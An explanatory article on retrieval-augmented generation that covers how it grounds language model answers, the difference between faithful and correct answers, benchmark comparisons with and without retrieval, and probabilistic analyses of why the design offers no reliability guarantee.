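# Retrieval-augmented generation: how it grounds language models and why it does not guarantee reliable answers

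## What retrieval-augmented generation is and what a guarantee would have to say

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions by fetching documents for each question and giving them to a language model. Without them, the model has only its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its trained weights alone. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name and the design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They noted that the knowledge in a trained model's weights is hard to revise, that the model gives little insight into where an answer comes from, and that it may produce hallucinations. "Hallucination" can mean a fluent statement that is false or one that the model's sources do not support, and much confusion about RAG comes from mixing the two.

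One of the paper's test questions, "Who is the President of Peru?", shows what retrieval changes. A model whose training text ends in the spring of 2026 will probably name José María Balcázar, who held the office from February to July of that year. If the system places AP's *Keiko Fujimori inaugurated as Peru's president following narrow election victory* (2026) ahead of the question, the same model, with the same weights, can answer that Keiko Fujimori took office on 28 July. Fujimori is Peru's ninth president in a decade, so an answer stored in weights is soon out of date, whereas an operator can update the documents in an afternoon. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) lists this ease of updating among the main benefits of the design, along with more accurate answers.

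### From documents to an answer

The corpus is the collection of documents that the system searches. Lewis and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018; a company might use its handbooks, and a search engine uses the web. Documents are usually too long to handle whole, so the operator cuts them into chunks, which the system stores and retrieves as single units. Lewis and colleagues cut every article into separate 100-word chunks, about 21 million in all. Cutting by length can split an argument, or put "she took office" in a different chunk from the sentence that names her.

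A neural network called an encoder then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with related meanings. The embeddings go into an index for fast search. When a question arrives, the retriever embeds it in the same way, compares it with the stored chunks and returns the k chunks with the highest scores. In the 2020 system, k was 5 or 10 during training. Comparing a question exactly with all 21 million chunks is slow, so the system used an approximate search, which can occasionally miss the best match.

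In the next step, augmentation (which some papers call packing), the system selects and orders the retrieved chunks and fits them into the model's prompt. The prompt has limited room, and chunks that do not fit have no influence on the answer. The model then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the question, the chunks and the text so far. It also draws on its parametric knowledge throughout. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8 per cent of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer, where a program that only copies passages from documents would have scored zero.

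Many systems add citations to their answers. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish models that write citations together with the answer from pipelines that write the answer first and then look for supporting documents. Citations added afterwards cannot show how the answer was produced.

Any of these steps can go wrong. In their survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that errors from indexing, retrieval and generation can compound and that the result is hard to trace to its origin.

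### The formulation of 2020

Lewis and colleagues wrote the whole system as a single probability model. Let x be the question, y an answer and z a retrieved document. Then

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the k documents that the retriever ranks highest. The term p(z | x) is the weight that the retriever gives to document z for question x. It grows with the inner product of the two embeddings, a single number that is large when they point the same way. The term p(y | x, z) is the probability that the generator writes answer y when it sees the question together with document z. The sign ≈ is there because the sum leaves out every document below rank k, as if its weight were zero.

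As an example with invented numbers, suppose the retriever returns two articles on Peru, the July report with weight 0.6 and an article from February with weight 0.4. The generator writes "Fujimori" with probability 0.95 given the July report and 0.05 given the February article. The system's probability of answering "Fujimori" is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. If the retriever swaps the two weights, the probability falls to 0.41, even though the generator hasn't changed. Both articles are relevant to the question, and both were accurate when they were published.

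This version, RAG-Sequence, assumes that one document is responsible for the entire answer. A variant, RAG-Token, computes the sum separately for each token, so different documents can supply different parts of a sentence. When RAG-Token generated a quiz clue about Hemingway, it relied most on one document as it began the title *The Sun Also Rises* and on another as it began *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first token of each title, the documents' weights evened out. This suggested that the generator could complete the titles from its own parameters, and it did so when given the opening words without retrieval. The source of an answer can therefore change from a retrieved document to the generator's parameters in the middle of a phrase.

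Training adjusts the retriever and generator together to raise the probability of the reference answers. It requires no labels for which document the retriever should have found, so the retriever learns to favour whichever documents help the generator reproduce those answers. The document encoder stays fixed, since changing it would mean rebuilding the index. The formula contains no term for whether z is true, and p(y | x) is the probability that the system produces an answer, not the probability that the answer is right.

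Current systems keep the outline but drop much of the mathematics. The retriever is often a separate product that was never trained with the generator. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025), for example, pairs an off-the-shelf retriever, Contriever, with models from the Llama, Falcon and Gemma families. In its experiments, the generator receives the question and all three or five retrieved passages at once, so it works with p(y | x, z₁, …, zₖ). This removes the sum over documents and the explicit weight for each one. When two passages disagree, the answer depends on computations inside the model that an operator cannot read directly.

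Other systems replace the fixed corpus with web search. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, draw on the company's ranking of web pages, and MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's AI Overviews gets things wrong* judged it highly likely that they use RAG. A web corpus changes daily, and strangers write it. In agentic retrieval, the model also decides what to search for next and when to stop. If it misreads the first document, that error affects the second query, and the retriever may return the most relevant documents for the wrong question.

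### Faithfulness and correctness

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the retrieved documents, even if they are wrong, and correct if it agrees with the facts. Fadeeva and colleagues make the same distinction for single claims. They call a claim faithful when the retrieved text entails it, and they point out that a claim can have either property without the other.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
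| Faithful | The document states that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The answer: Berlin. | An old forum post recommends glue on pizza. The answer: put glue on pizza. |
| Unfaithful | The document praises Berlin's nightlife and does not mention capitals. The answer: Berlin is the capital of Germany. | A chapter title asks whether Barack Obama was a Muslim president; an article on presidents' religions does not mention Islam. The answer: he was. |

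The Berlin cases adapt an example from Wallat and colleagues. The two errors come from the first weeks of AI Overviews in 2024. Fast Company Middle East traced the pizza advice to old Reddit posts, and a recommendation to eat rocks to the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. A system that accurately repeats such a text would pass a test of faithfulness alone. By contrast, the Obama summary listed the chapter and the article as its sources, but neither supports the claim, according to SlashGear's *6 Of The Worst Mistakes Google's New AI Overview Has Made*.

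Fadeeva and colleagues connect the two properties in one equation:

P(true) = P(faithful) · P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) · P(true | unfaithful)

Suppose a vendor reports that 95 per cent of claims are faithful. If 90 per cent of the faithful claims and 60 per cent of the others are true, then 88.5 per cent of all claims are true. If the corpus is badly out of date and only half of the faithful claims are true, with the others unchanged, the figure falls to 50.5 per cent, though the faithfulness score is the same. The score alone therefore doesn't guarantee any minimum level of correctness. This matters because, according to the paper, most benchmarks for RAG measure faithfulness, and some label a true but unsupported statement a hallucination, a word its authors would keep for false statements. A lawyer who must be able to show the source for every sentence might reasonably prefer to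 count unsupported statements as well.

Improving one property can also damage the other. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) describes earlier methods that made models rely less on their parametric knowledge but also accept flawed documents more often. Its own method reduced errors from over-reliance on parametric knowledge by 6.8 per cent on average, but reduced errors from accepting flawed documents by only 1.6 per cent. *When Context Misleads* (2026) still treats conflict between sources as a problem to solve, and proposes using the user's intent to decide whether the prompt, the retrieved text or the model's memory should prevail.

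### The four parts of a guarantee

A system-level error is a wrong output of the whole pipeline, and it can occur even when each component passes its own test. In the Peruvian example, suppose the index holds only the February article and a user asks in October 2026 who is president. The retriever finds the most relevant document in the index, the prompt contains it in full, and the model faithfully reports that Balcázar is president. The answer is wrong, but testing each component separately would have found no fault.

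A reliability guarantee is a proved bound on how often the whole system makes such errors. It needs four parts: the event it bounds, a probability, the population of cases, and the assumptions under which the bound holds. For example, a firm might promise its employees that the assistant will give false answers to their questions about the September edition of the leave policy at most 5 per cent of the time, provided that future questions come from the same source as the labelled ones on which the firm tested it.

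The event here is a false answer. An unfaithful answer and a true answer that omits something essential are different events, and each would need its own bound. Someone must also be able to recognise the event, which is hard. When Fadeeva and colleagues had a model with web search label claims, about 90 per cent of its "true" labels were right, but only about 40 per cent of its "false" or "unverifiable" labels were. For one of the models under test, manual review of the doubtful labels raised overall accuracy from 78 to 91 per cent. A bound computed from the unreviewed labels would have counted many correct answers as errors.

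The 5 per cent probability of error applies to the population of questions as a whole. If one question in ten concerns parental leave, the assistant can get half of those wrong and still meet the guarantee, as long as it makes no mistakes elsewhere. An employee asking about parental leave therefore can't assume that the chance of a wrong answer is only 5 per cent.

Whether an accuracy figure still holds when circumstances change depends on the population and assumptions behind it. A test by Lewis and colleagues illustrates this, though they designed it to show how easily a RAG system can be updated. They listed 82 world leadership positions whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked their system who held each one. With the 2016 index it named 70 per cent of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 index 68 per cent of the 2018 leaders. When the index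 and the question were from different years, accuracy fell to 12 per cent (2018 index, 2016 leaders) and 4 per cent (2016 index, 2018 leaders). The trained components were the same in all four runs. The 68 per cent figure therefore applies to a system whose documents match the date of the question, and is almost no guide to accuracy when they do not match. Even for matched dates, it is a measurement on 82 questions and not a guarantee. If those questions were a random sample, chance alone would still leave a margin of about ten percentage points either way.

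A guarantee can be useful even though it rests on assumptions, as every statistical bound does. Conformal methods, for instance, can derive bounds for a RAG system from labelled examples, assuming that past and future cases are interchangeable. RAG itself is a design and comes with no such bound. The survey by Ni and colleagues defines reliability as consistent, accurate performance under various conditions, which is a sensible aim but doesn't specify how often the system may fail or under which conditions.

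A citation does not provide such a guarantee, though vendors and users often treat it as one. It does not limit how often any specific kind of error occurs, since a wrong answer can accurately cite a document that is itself wrong. It also gives no probability, applies to a single answer rather than a population of questions, and does not state what must hold for the cited document to be true, current and properly read. Lewis and colleagues cautioned that Wikipedia, or any other external source, will probably never be entirely factual.

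Even a document cited in an answer may not be where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues count a citation as good only if the document supports the statement and causally influenced what the model wrote. They call this "citation faithfulness", a narrower sense than the one in the table above. In their experiment, up to 57 per cent of citations failed this requirement, apparently because the model had answered from its weights and then attached a document that fitted. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the share may be quite different today. A reader can check whether the cited page supports the sentence, but cannot tell from the page whether the model used it.

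## Comparisons with and without retrieval: what grounding improves

Running the same model on the same questions with and without retrieved documents shows how much the documents matter on average. Lewis and colleagues proposed RAG in 2020 partly to reduce hallucination. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) states that RAG makes unsupported claims less likely but gives no statistical guarantee for the final answer. The size of the gain depends on the questions, the model and, above all, the documents.

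### Near-perfect scores with clean documents

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, tested five models on 700 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Each model answered each question once without documents and once with five chunks from a corpus free of deliberate errors.

| Model | Correct without retrieval (%) | Correct with clean documents (%) | Gain (points) |
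|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 16.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 21.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 56.3 |

The weakest model, Llama, gained the most. With documents, its gap to the best model fell from 44 points to 1.4. Without them it scored about 42 per cent, but each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. If Llama guessed whenever it did not know an answer, it knew only about 23 per cent of the answers (0.23 + 0.77 × 0.25 ≈ 0.42).

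These scores are a best case because Yang and colleagues built the corpus from the test questions, rewriting each one as a short reference article. The article repeats the question as its topic, states which option is correct, and lists all four options with an asterisk next to the right one. Retrieval is therefore easy, since the user's question appears almost word for word in the document. The model only has to find the right article among the five and copy a letter from it. A company handbook rarely contains an employee's exact question, and the answer may depend on two passages in different chunks.

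The scoring has a similar limitation. The program compares each answer with MMLU's answer key, and the documents come from the same key. If the key is wrong, so is the document, and a model that copies the error gets a point. The test therefore measures agreement with the key, even where the key is wrong.

The scores without retrieval are uncertain too. Yang and colleagues note that MMLU questions probably appear in the models' training data, which inflates these scores. On a company's private documents, a model would know less beforehand and might gain more from retrieval. The scoring program, however, may have lowered the scores without retrieval. It takes the first A, B, C or D in a response, so it may misread a correct answer that opens with an explanation. Documents that give the answer as a letter could lead the model to reply in the expected format, and part of the gain would then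 come from formatting. Misread answers might help explain why Opus 4.6 scored eight points below the older Sonnet 4 without documents, but the paper does not test this.

Even Qwen, with its perfect score, may have an error rate above zero. A model that gets 0.43 per cent of such questions wrong would answer 700 in a row correctly about one time in twenty.

### Rare facts and small models

Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with more realistic documents. For questions asking for a short biography, the model received the person's Wikipedia page. For Natural Questions, it received a longer passage that annotators had marked as containing the answer. For competition mathematics, it received background knowledge written by gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. The same small model judged whether each response contained enough correct information to answer the question. Chen and colleagues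 call this measure sufficient correctness.

The documents helped models of every size tested, from 135 million to 8 billion parameters. The benefit was especially clear for biographies and search questions, where a model may lack the fact. In mathematics, the Qwen models benefited less from documents as they grew larger. The smallest Qwen model improved sharply in mathematics when it could reason step by step before answering, but reasoning had little effect on the factual questions. A document can supply a date of birth or a theorem, but the model still has to work out how to apply the theorem.

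A separate set of 198 questions covered less well-known people. On these, Qwen3-4B with a reference performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which were among the strongest models of late 2025. This is probably because training text mentions an obscure person only a few times, so even a large model retains little about them. When the person's page is in the prompt, the model can read the answer instead of recalling it, and a model with 4 billion parameters can do this well. Increasing the size from 4 to 8 billion parameters improved performance much less than increasing it from 0.6 to 4 billion. A small, cheap model may therefore be enough for an operator with good documents.

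The result depends on finding the right page, which the experiment didn't test. Chen and colleagues assumed an "oracle retriever", which always supplies a document that contains the answer or enough information to deduce it. The judge was also given this document, so it might have marked down true statements that were missing from the Wikipedia page, which would favour the model that was given the page. Sufficient correctness measures whether enough correct information is present, so an answer can pass even if it also contains a false sentence. The comparison shows that documents make answers more useful, but it doesn't directly count hallucinations. Most of the paper is about using conformal methods to remove false claims after generation.

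### Browsing on and off

Tests by AI developers come closer to ordinary use, because the model has to find its own documents. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety documentation, describes tests with browsing on and off. With browsing on, the model can search the web and read pages before it answers, a form of agentic retrieval. The questions came from FActScore, which asks for biographies, and LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific objects such as people and places. OpenAI's earlier model o3 listed the factual claims in each answer, then used a browser to mark each as true, false or unsure.

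The table gives the percentage of claims that contained an error, taken from OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The model gpt-5-thinking is the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers.

| Questions | gpt-5-thinking, browsing off | gpt-5-thinking, browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
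| LongFact, concepts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7 | 1.0 | 24.2 | 5.7 |

Browsing reduced the error rate in every row. It removed about three quarters of both models' errors on biographies, but on concepts only roughly a third of gpt-5-thinking's errors and a quarter of o3's. This fits the results on little-known people, since a biography consists largely of names and dates that a model may have seen only once or twice in training, whereas thousands of texts explain a broad concept.

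The choice of model mattered more than browsing in these tests. On all three sets of questions, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without browsing than o3 made with it. A vendor that credits retrieval for a low error rate should therefore show how the same model performs without retrieval.

Long answers can also hide gaps in parametric knowledge, because the model can choose facts that it reproduces reliably. A question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, asks for one particular fact, and gpt-5-thinking answered 40 per cent of them incorrectly without web access. Browsing helps here too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* explains that o3 did better on short factual questions than in its original system card because the earlier tests were run without browsing.

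An error rate can also fall because a model answers fewer questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, again without web access. The model o4-mini answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly and 75 per cent incorrectly, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent incorrectly, and declined 52 per cent. A fair test of retrieval therefore needs to count correct, incorrect and declined answers separately, because a lower error rate alone could mean that the documents made the model more cautious, not more knowledgeable.

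### How the error rate depends on the test

OpenAI also tested its models with browsing enabled on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5 per cent of gpt-5-thinking's claims contained errors, compared with at most 1.0 per cent in the tests above. Both the questions and the grading differed, so the charts don't show how much each contributed to the gap. Still, an office that expects a 1 per cent error rate because of the biography test could see a much higher one.

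The grading model adds some uncertainty. People who independently checked claims from the ChatGPT test agreed with the grader 75 per cent of the time, though OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. When browsing is on, the grader and the model it checks both rely on the web, so if both find the same false page, the grader will probably mark the false claim as true. The measured benefit of browsing may therefore be somewhat too large.

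Whether errors are counted per response or per claim matters just as much. For GPT-5.2 with browsing, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an error rate below 1 per cent in five fields, including law, tax and current events. Samaa TV's *GPT-5.2 released* reports an average hallucination rate of 10.9 per cent, falling to 5.8 per cent with web access. According to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%*, 5.8 per cent is the share of responses with at least one major error, and only 0.8 per cent of individual claims were wrong. Both outlets are secondary sources, but this explanation is consistent with OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, which notes that claim-level rates are far lower because most responses contain many claims. For someone who relies on a whole tax memo, the rate per response is more useful.

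### Current facts and checkable claims

Retrieval can also replace outdated facts. MMLU questions and biographies don't test this well because most of their answers stay the same from year to year. The best evidence is still the world-leader test by Lewis and colleagues, in which accuracy depended on whether the index matched the date of the question. GPT-5.2's low error rate on current events is consistent with this, but the figure is only for the model with browsing, so it doesn't show how much browsing contributed.

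The third benefit is that a reader can check the answer. For example, an academic citation needs the right author, title, year and journal, and a model that works from memory can easily combine details from different papers. *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, a news article republished by Human Progress, reports that GPT-5 got 39 per cent of citations wrong without internet access, even though it fabricated or muddled half as many as GPT-4o. A system connected to an academic database can copy the details from a real record, and the reader can open the paper.

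A link to a source gives readers a chance to notice an error in the answer before acting on it, but only if they check the source. The experiments above score only the answers, so they don't measure this benefit. It could be large for a researcher who opens every paper and close to zero for a customer who reads only the first sentence.

### What an average gain leaves open

An average gain is the difference between two groups of questions:

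gain = share of questions corrected − share of questions spoiled

Retrieval "corrects" a question if the model gets it wrong without documents and right with them, and "spoils" it if the reverse happens. If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, retrieval may have corrected 10 per cent of the questions and spoiled none, or corrected 25 per cent and spoiled 15. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second, many users would have received a better answer without retrieval.

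When Yang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4 clean documents, it answered only 0.6 per cent of the questions incorrectly, so retrieval can't have turned more than that share of its answers from right to wrong. OpenAI's charts don't allow the same calculation because they give average error rates for the claims in each setting, and the model may make different claims when it browses.

Even a complete count of the answers that retrieval corrected and those it made wrong would apply only to the tested questions and corpus. Yang and colleagues kept the models, questions and retriever the same but put factual errors into the documents, and Llama then did worse than it had with no documents.

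## Formal analysis: how errors combine across stages, repeated use and changed conditions

Firms often test the components of a RAG system separately, on one set of questions and at one time. They then use the whole system repeatedly as the questions and documents change. Elementary probability shows when the test results still hold under these conditions.

### Whether the evidence reaches the prompt

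Let C stand for a correct answer and E for the event that the evidence needed for it reaches the model's prompt. Every question either has its evidence in the prompt or lacks it, so

P(C) = P(E) · P(C | E) + P(not E) · P(C | not E)

P(E) depends on retrieval and augmentation, and P(C | E) on how well the model reads the prompt. P(C | not E) depends on the model's parametric knowledge and luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence arrives for 92 per cent of questions, and that the model is right on 93 per cent of those and on 10 per cent of the rest. The system then answers 0.92 × 0.93 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 86.4 per cent of questions correctly. Even if the model were always right when the evidence arrived, this would rise only to 92.8 per cent.

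Many published scores estimate just one of these terms. For example, the oracle retriever of Chen and colleagues sets P(E) to 1. Lewis and colleagues reported 11.8 per cent accuracy on questions whose answer was not in any retrieved document, which estimates P(C | not E).

The terms also affect each other. If the operator retrieves 20 chunks instead of 5, P(E) may rise from 92 to 96 per cent, but the model then has to pick out the right passage from more irrelevant ones. If P(C | E) falls from 93 to 88 per cent as a result, overall accuracy drops to 84.9 per cent. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports cases in which retrieval covered more of the evidence but the answers got worse.

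### Adding up the stages

The probability that at least one of several failures happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a standard inequality called the union bound. It holds even when the failures are related, because any overlap only makes the sum too large. A firm can apply it to a RAG system by defining one failure per stage. Retrieval fails if the needed passage is not among the k retrieved chunks. Augmentation fails if the retriever found the passage but it does not get into the prompt. Generation fails if the passage is in the prompt and the answer is still wrong.

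Suppose that retrieval fails on 5 per cent of questions, augmentation loses the passage in 3 per cent of the remaining cases, and the generator errs on 7 per cent of the prompts that contain the passage. By the union bound, the system is wrong at most 5 + 3 + 7 = 15 per cent of the time. Multiplying the success rates shows that 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.93 = 85.7 per cent of questions pass every stage, so at most 14.3 per cent of answers are wrong. The sum is slightly higher because it treats the 3 and 7 per cent as shares of all questions.

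The bound requires that an answer is correct whenever every stage succeeds. The question about Peru's president broke this condition, since every stage succeeded but the answer was wrong because the article was out of date. The firm can repair the bound by adding the share of needed passages that are false or outdated. If that share is 4 per cent, the bound rises to 19 per cent.

It can also be unclear whether the needed evidence reached the generator, because an answer may depend on several chunks. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) attributes an error to the generator if more than half of the chunks known to contain the answer reached it. If an answer needs three chunks and only two arrive, this rule attributes the error to the generator even though it lacked necessary evidence. The bound still holds as long as every wrong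 answer is counted against some stage, but the firm may repair the wrong component.

The other condition is that the firm measures each rate on the inputs that the stage receives in the assembled system. A generator's error rate on ideal passages puts no upper limit on its error rate with ordinary ones. Suppose the generator's 7 per cent comes from a test in which every prompt contained one ideal passage. In use, the prompt also contains four passages from older editions of the leave policy, and the model follows the wrong edition in 20 per cent of cases. At least 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.80 = 26.3 per cent of questions now fail at some stage, although every test result was accurate. All of these answers are wrong unless the model happens to guess right when the evidence is missing.

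Improvements measured separately may not add up when techniques are combined. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) combined three techniques that were expected, from their individual gains, to improve retrieval quality by 47 per cent. The actual improvement was 17 per cent. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), which classifies 150 production incidents, concludes that systems built from several AI components fail in ways that the individual components do not.

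Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If the generator erred on 14 of 200 test prompts, its measured error rate is 7 per cent, but a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 11 per cent. A careful firm would use the upper ends of such intervals in the sum. If it can check final answers, it can measure the error rate of the whole system directly and use the separate rates mainly to find what to fix.

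### Several questions in a row

Suppose the 15 per cent bound holds for each answer and an employee asks the assistant seven questions. The union bound then limits the probability of at least one error to 7 × 0.15 = 1.05. Since no probability can exceed 1, the union bound gives no information for seven or more questions.

If each answer is wrong with probability 0.15, independently of the others, the chance of seven correct answers is 0.85⁷, or about 0.32. But errors may cluster. The assistant might fail on every question from 15 per cent of employees, perhaps because the corpus lacks the rules for their country, and never fail for anyone else. Then 85 per cent of employees get seven correct answers. Errors could also be spread so evenly that every employee gets at least one wrong answer. In all three cases the error rate per question is 15 per cent. That rate determines the average number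 of errors in seven questions, 1.05, but not the share of employees who get seven correct answers.

Long error-free periods require very low error rates. By the union bound, an error rate of 0.005 per cent per question guarantees at least a 95 per cent chance of no error in 1,000 questions. If errors are independent, the rate can be only slightly higher for the same chance.

These calculations assume the same error rate for every question. That assumption fails when outputs change later inputs, as they do in agentic retrieval. Some assistants also save their answers in the corpus, where they can return as self-authored references, meaning retrieved documents that the same model wrote earlier. The general formula is then

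P(no error in T uses) = (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − p_T)

where pₜ is the probability of an error at use t, given that there has been none before. A test with a fresh index measures only p₁.

When a system saves its answers to its own index, its average error rate can rise even if no component changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant errs on 5 per cent of questions while the index contains none of its own mistakes, and on 30 per cent once it contains at least one. If every mistake is saved and stays in the index, the average error rate is 5 per cent at the first question, 14 per cent at the tenth and 28 per cent at the fiftieth. Feedback can also help, for example if staff correct each answer before the system saves it. But without evidence, it is not safe to assume that such a system's error rate is constant or that its errors are independent.

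### Reusing the test questions

Developers also reuse their test questions, which can make a system look better than it is. A typical team tries many prompts and retrieval settings on the same questions and keeps the combination with the best score. Some of that score is luck that won't carry over to new questions.

Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, derived a limit on this effect for errors scored between 0 and 1:

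average gap ≤ √(I / 2k)

The gap is the difference between the error rate in use and the error rate on the k examples that guided the choice. I is how much information the final prompt carries about those examples, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). A choice among M fixed candidates carries at most ln M nats. With 64 candidates and 200 examples, the average gap is therefore at most √(4.16 / 400), or about 10 percentage points.

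The actual gap may be smaller. If each of the 64 candidates had a true error rate of 10 per cent and their errors were independent, the best one would typically have a measured error rate of about 5 per cent. The formula allows for a larger gap because it also covers error rates near 50 per cent, where chance differences are larger.

Information adds up over rounds of editing, so the limit grows from 10 to about 18 points after three rounds, each with a choice among 64 new candidates. Li and Long also constructed cases in which the gap comes within a constant factor of the limit, so no general formula can give a much lower limit.

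Their theorem assumes that the model's weights stay fixed and that the stored examples and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Applying it also requires a record of every choice that depended on the data, or some other limit on how much information the choices used. A team that has been rewording its prompt informally for months has no such record. Chunks from the same document also provide less evidence than independent examples. A simple remedy is to test the final system once on new questions that played no part in its design, which removes the selection effect but not ordinary sampling error. Li and Long stress that choosing examples adaptively can improve a system. However, the score used for the choice is poor evidence of how well the system will do.

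### When the cases change

Distribution shift can be expressed as a distance. The total variation distance between the cases in the test and the cases in use is the smallest share of test cases that one would have to replace to obtain the distribution in use. For two distributions P and Q over cases z, it equals

d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

If each case has a loss between 0 and 1, replacing a case can change its loss by at most 1, so the expected loss changes by at most d. When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a system with a 5 per cent error rate in the test can have an error rate of up to 25 per cent when the distance d is 0.2.

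The bound is the highest error rate the shift could produce, and the actual rate may be lower. The system reaches the bound if it answered all the replaced questions correctly and gets all the new ones wrong. If its error rate on the replaced questions was also 5 per cent, and it still gets all the new ones wrong, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 5 + 20 = 24 per cent. If it answers the new questions as well as the old ones, the error rate stays at 5 per cent.

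A "case" must include the question, the documents, the facts at that moment and anything else that affects whether the answer is correct. Replacing the model or the retriever may change the loss even when these stay the same, so the case must also include the component version. In the world-leader test by Lewis and colleagues, switching to the index from the wrong year changed every case, so the distance was 1. At that distance, the theorem is consistent with any error rate and so doesn't help the operator.

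Operators rarely know the distance in deployment. Most questions are worded uniquely, so two samples may share almost no sentences even if they come from the same users. Estimating the distance therefore requires assumptions about which questions are similar enough to count as the same. Operators usually do not know the correct answers either. When Peru's president changed, the wording of the question stayed the same, so a monitor that tracks only wording would not have detected the change.

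Monitoring can show that a shift has happened, but not that it is small. Suppose a program can tell test questions from recent ones with 60 per cent accuracy, given equal numbers of each. Ignoring sampling error, the distance is then at least 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.2. A better program might reveal a larger distance, so this test can't supply the upper limit that the bound on errors needs. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) accordingly treats the evidence for a reliability claim as valid only while the failure definition and the specified operating conditions stay materially the same.

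### Limits of embedding retrieval

The results so far apply to almost any system with several stages. Other theorems show that individual components can't do certain things, however well developers train them.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, studied retrievers that represent each document and each query by one embedding. They asked how many numbers, or dimensions, an embedding needs if the retriever is to be able to return every possible set of k documents from a corpus of n. Their theorem assumes that all embeddings have length 1. It also requires a margin: for each set there must be a query that scores every document in the set at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

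d ≥ ln(number of possible sets) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

The proof is geometric. Two queries that return different sets rank at least one pair of documents in opposite orders, and the margin puts these queries at least 2γ apart. If we pick one query for each set, balls of radius γ around them therefore don't overlap. These balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of them.

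With γ = 0.1, which the paper describes as approximately standard in practice, Weller and colleagues obtained these minimum numbers of dimensions:

| Documents in the corpus | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 100 million | 16 | 71 | 617 | 5,217 |

Most embeddings for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096. A system that retrieves 5 or 10 chunks therefore has well over the minimum number of dimensions, and the theorem alone rules out little for it. Without the margin, roughly 2k dimensions are enough for a corpus of any size, but the construction generally requires infinitely precise numbers.

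The number of dimensions needed may be much higher than the theorem's minimum. Weller and colleagues also optimised the vectors directly on the test data, without a language model, as a best case. For 100 documents and k = 2, the theorem requires 4 dimensions, but the optimisation needed more than 18. A curve fitted to these results, and extrapolated far beyond the small corpora in the experiment, suggests that 1,024 dimensions could handle about 4 million documents and 4,096 dimensions about 250 million. Other researchers needed fewer dimensions with a different training objective and no margin, so the curve depends partly on the method.

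Weller and colleagues then built a data set called LIMIT with 50,000 short documents about what people like and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes apples?", each with two relevant documents. Leading embedding models of 2025 struggled to find even 20 per cent of the relevant documents in their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 documents, the best model placed fewer than 60 per cent of the relevant documents in the top two.

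The theorem can't explain the failure on the small version, because 12 dimensions are enough to represent its 46 documents and the models had at least 1,024. Training on similar examples helped very little, but training on the test queries themselves nearly solved the task. The models could represent the right combinations but had not learned to do so in a way that carried over to new queries.

Other architectures avoid this particular limit. BM25, an older method that matches words, found 97.8 per cent of the relevant documents on the small version. However, its performance fell by more than 89 per cent when synonyms replaced the original words. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly with the 46 documents in its prompt, but putting millions of documents in a prompt would be impractical.

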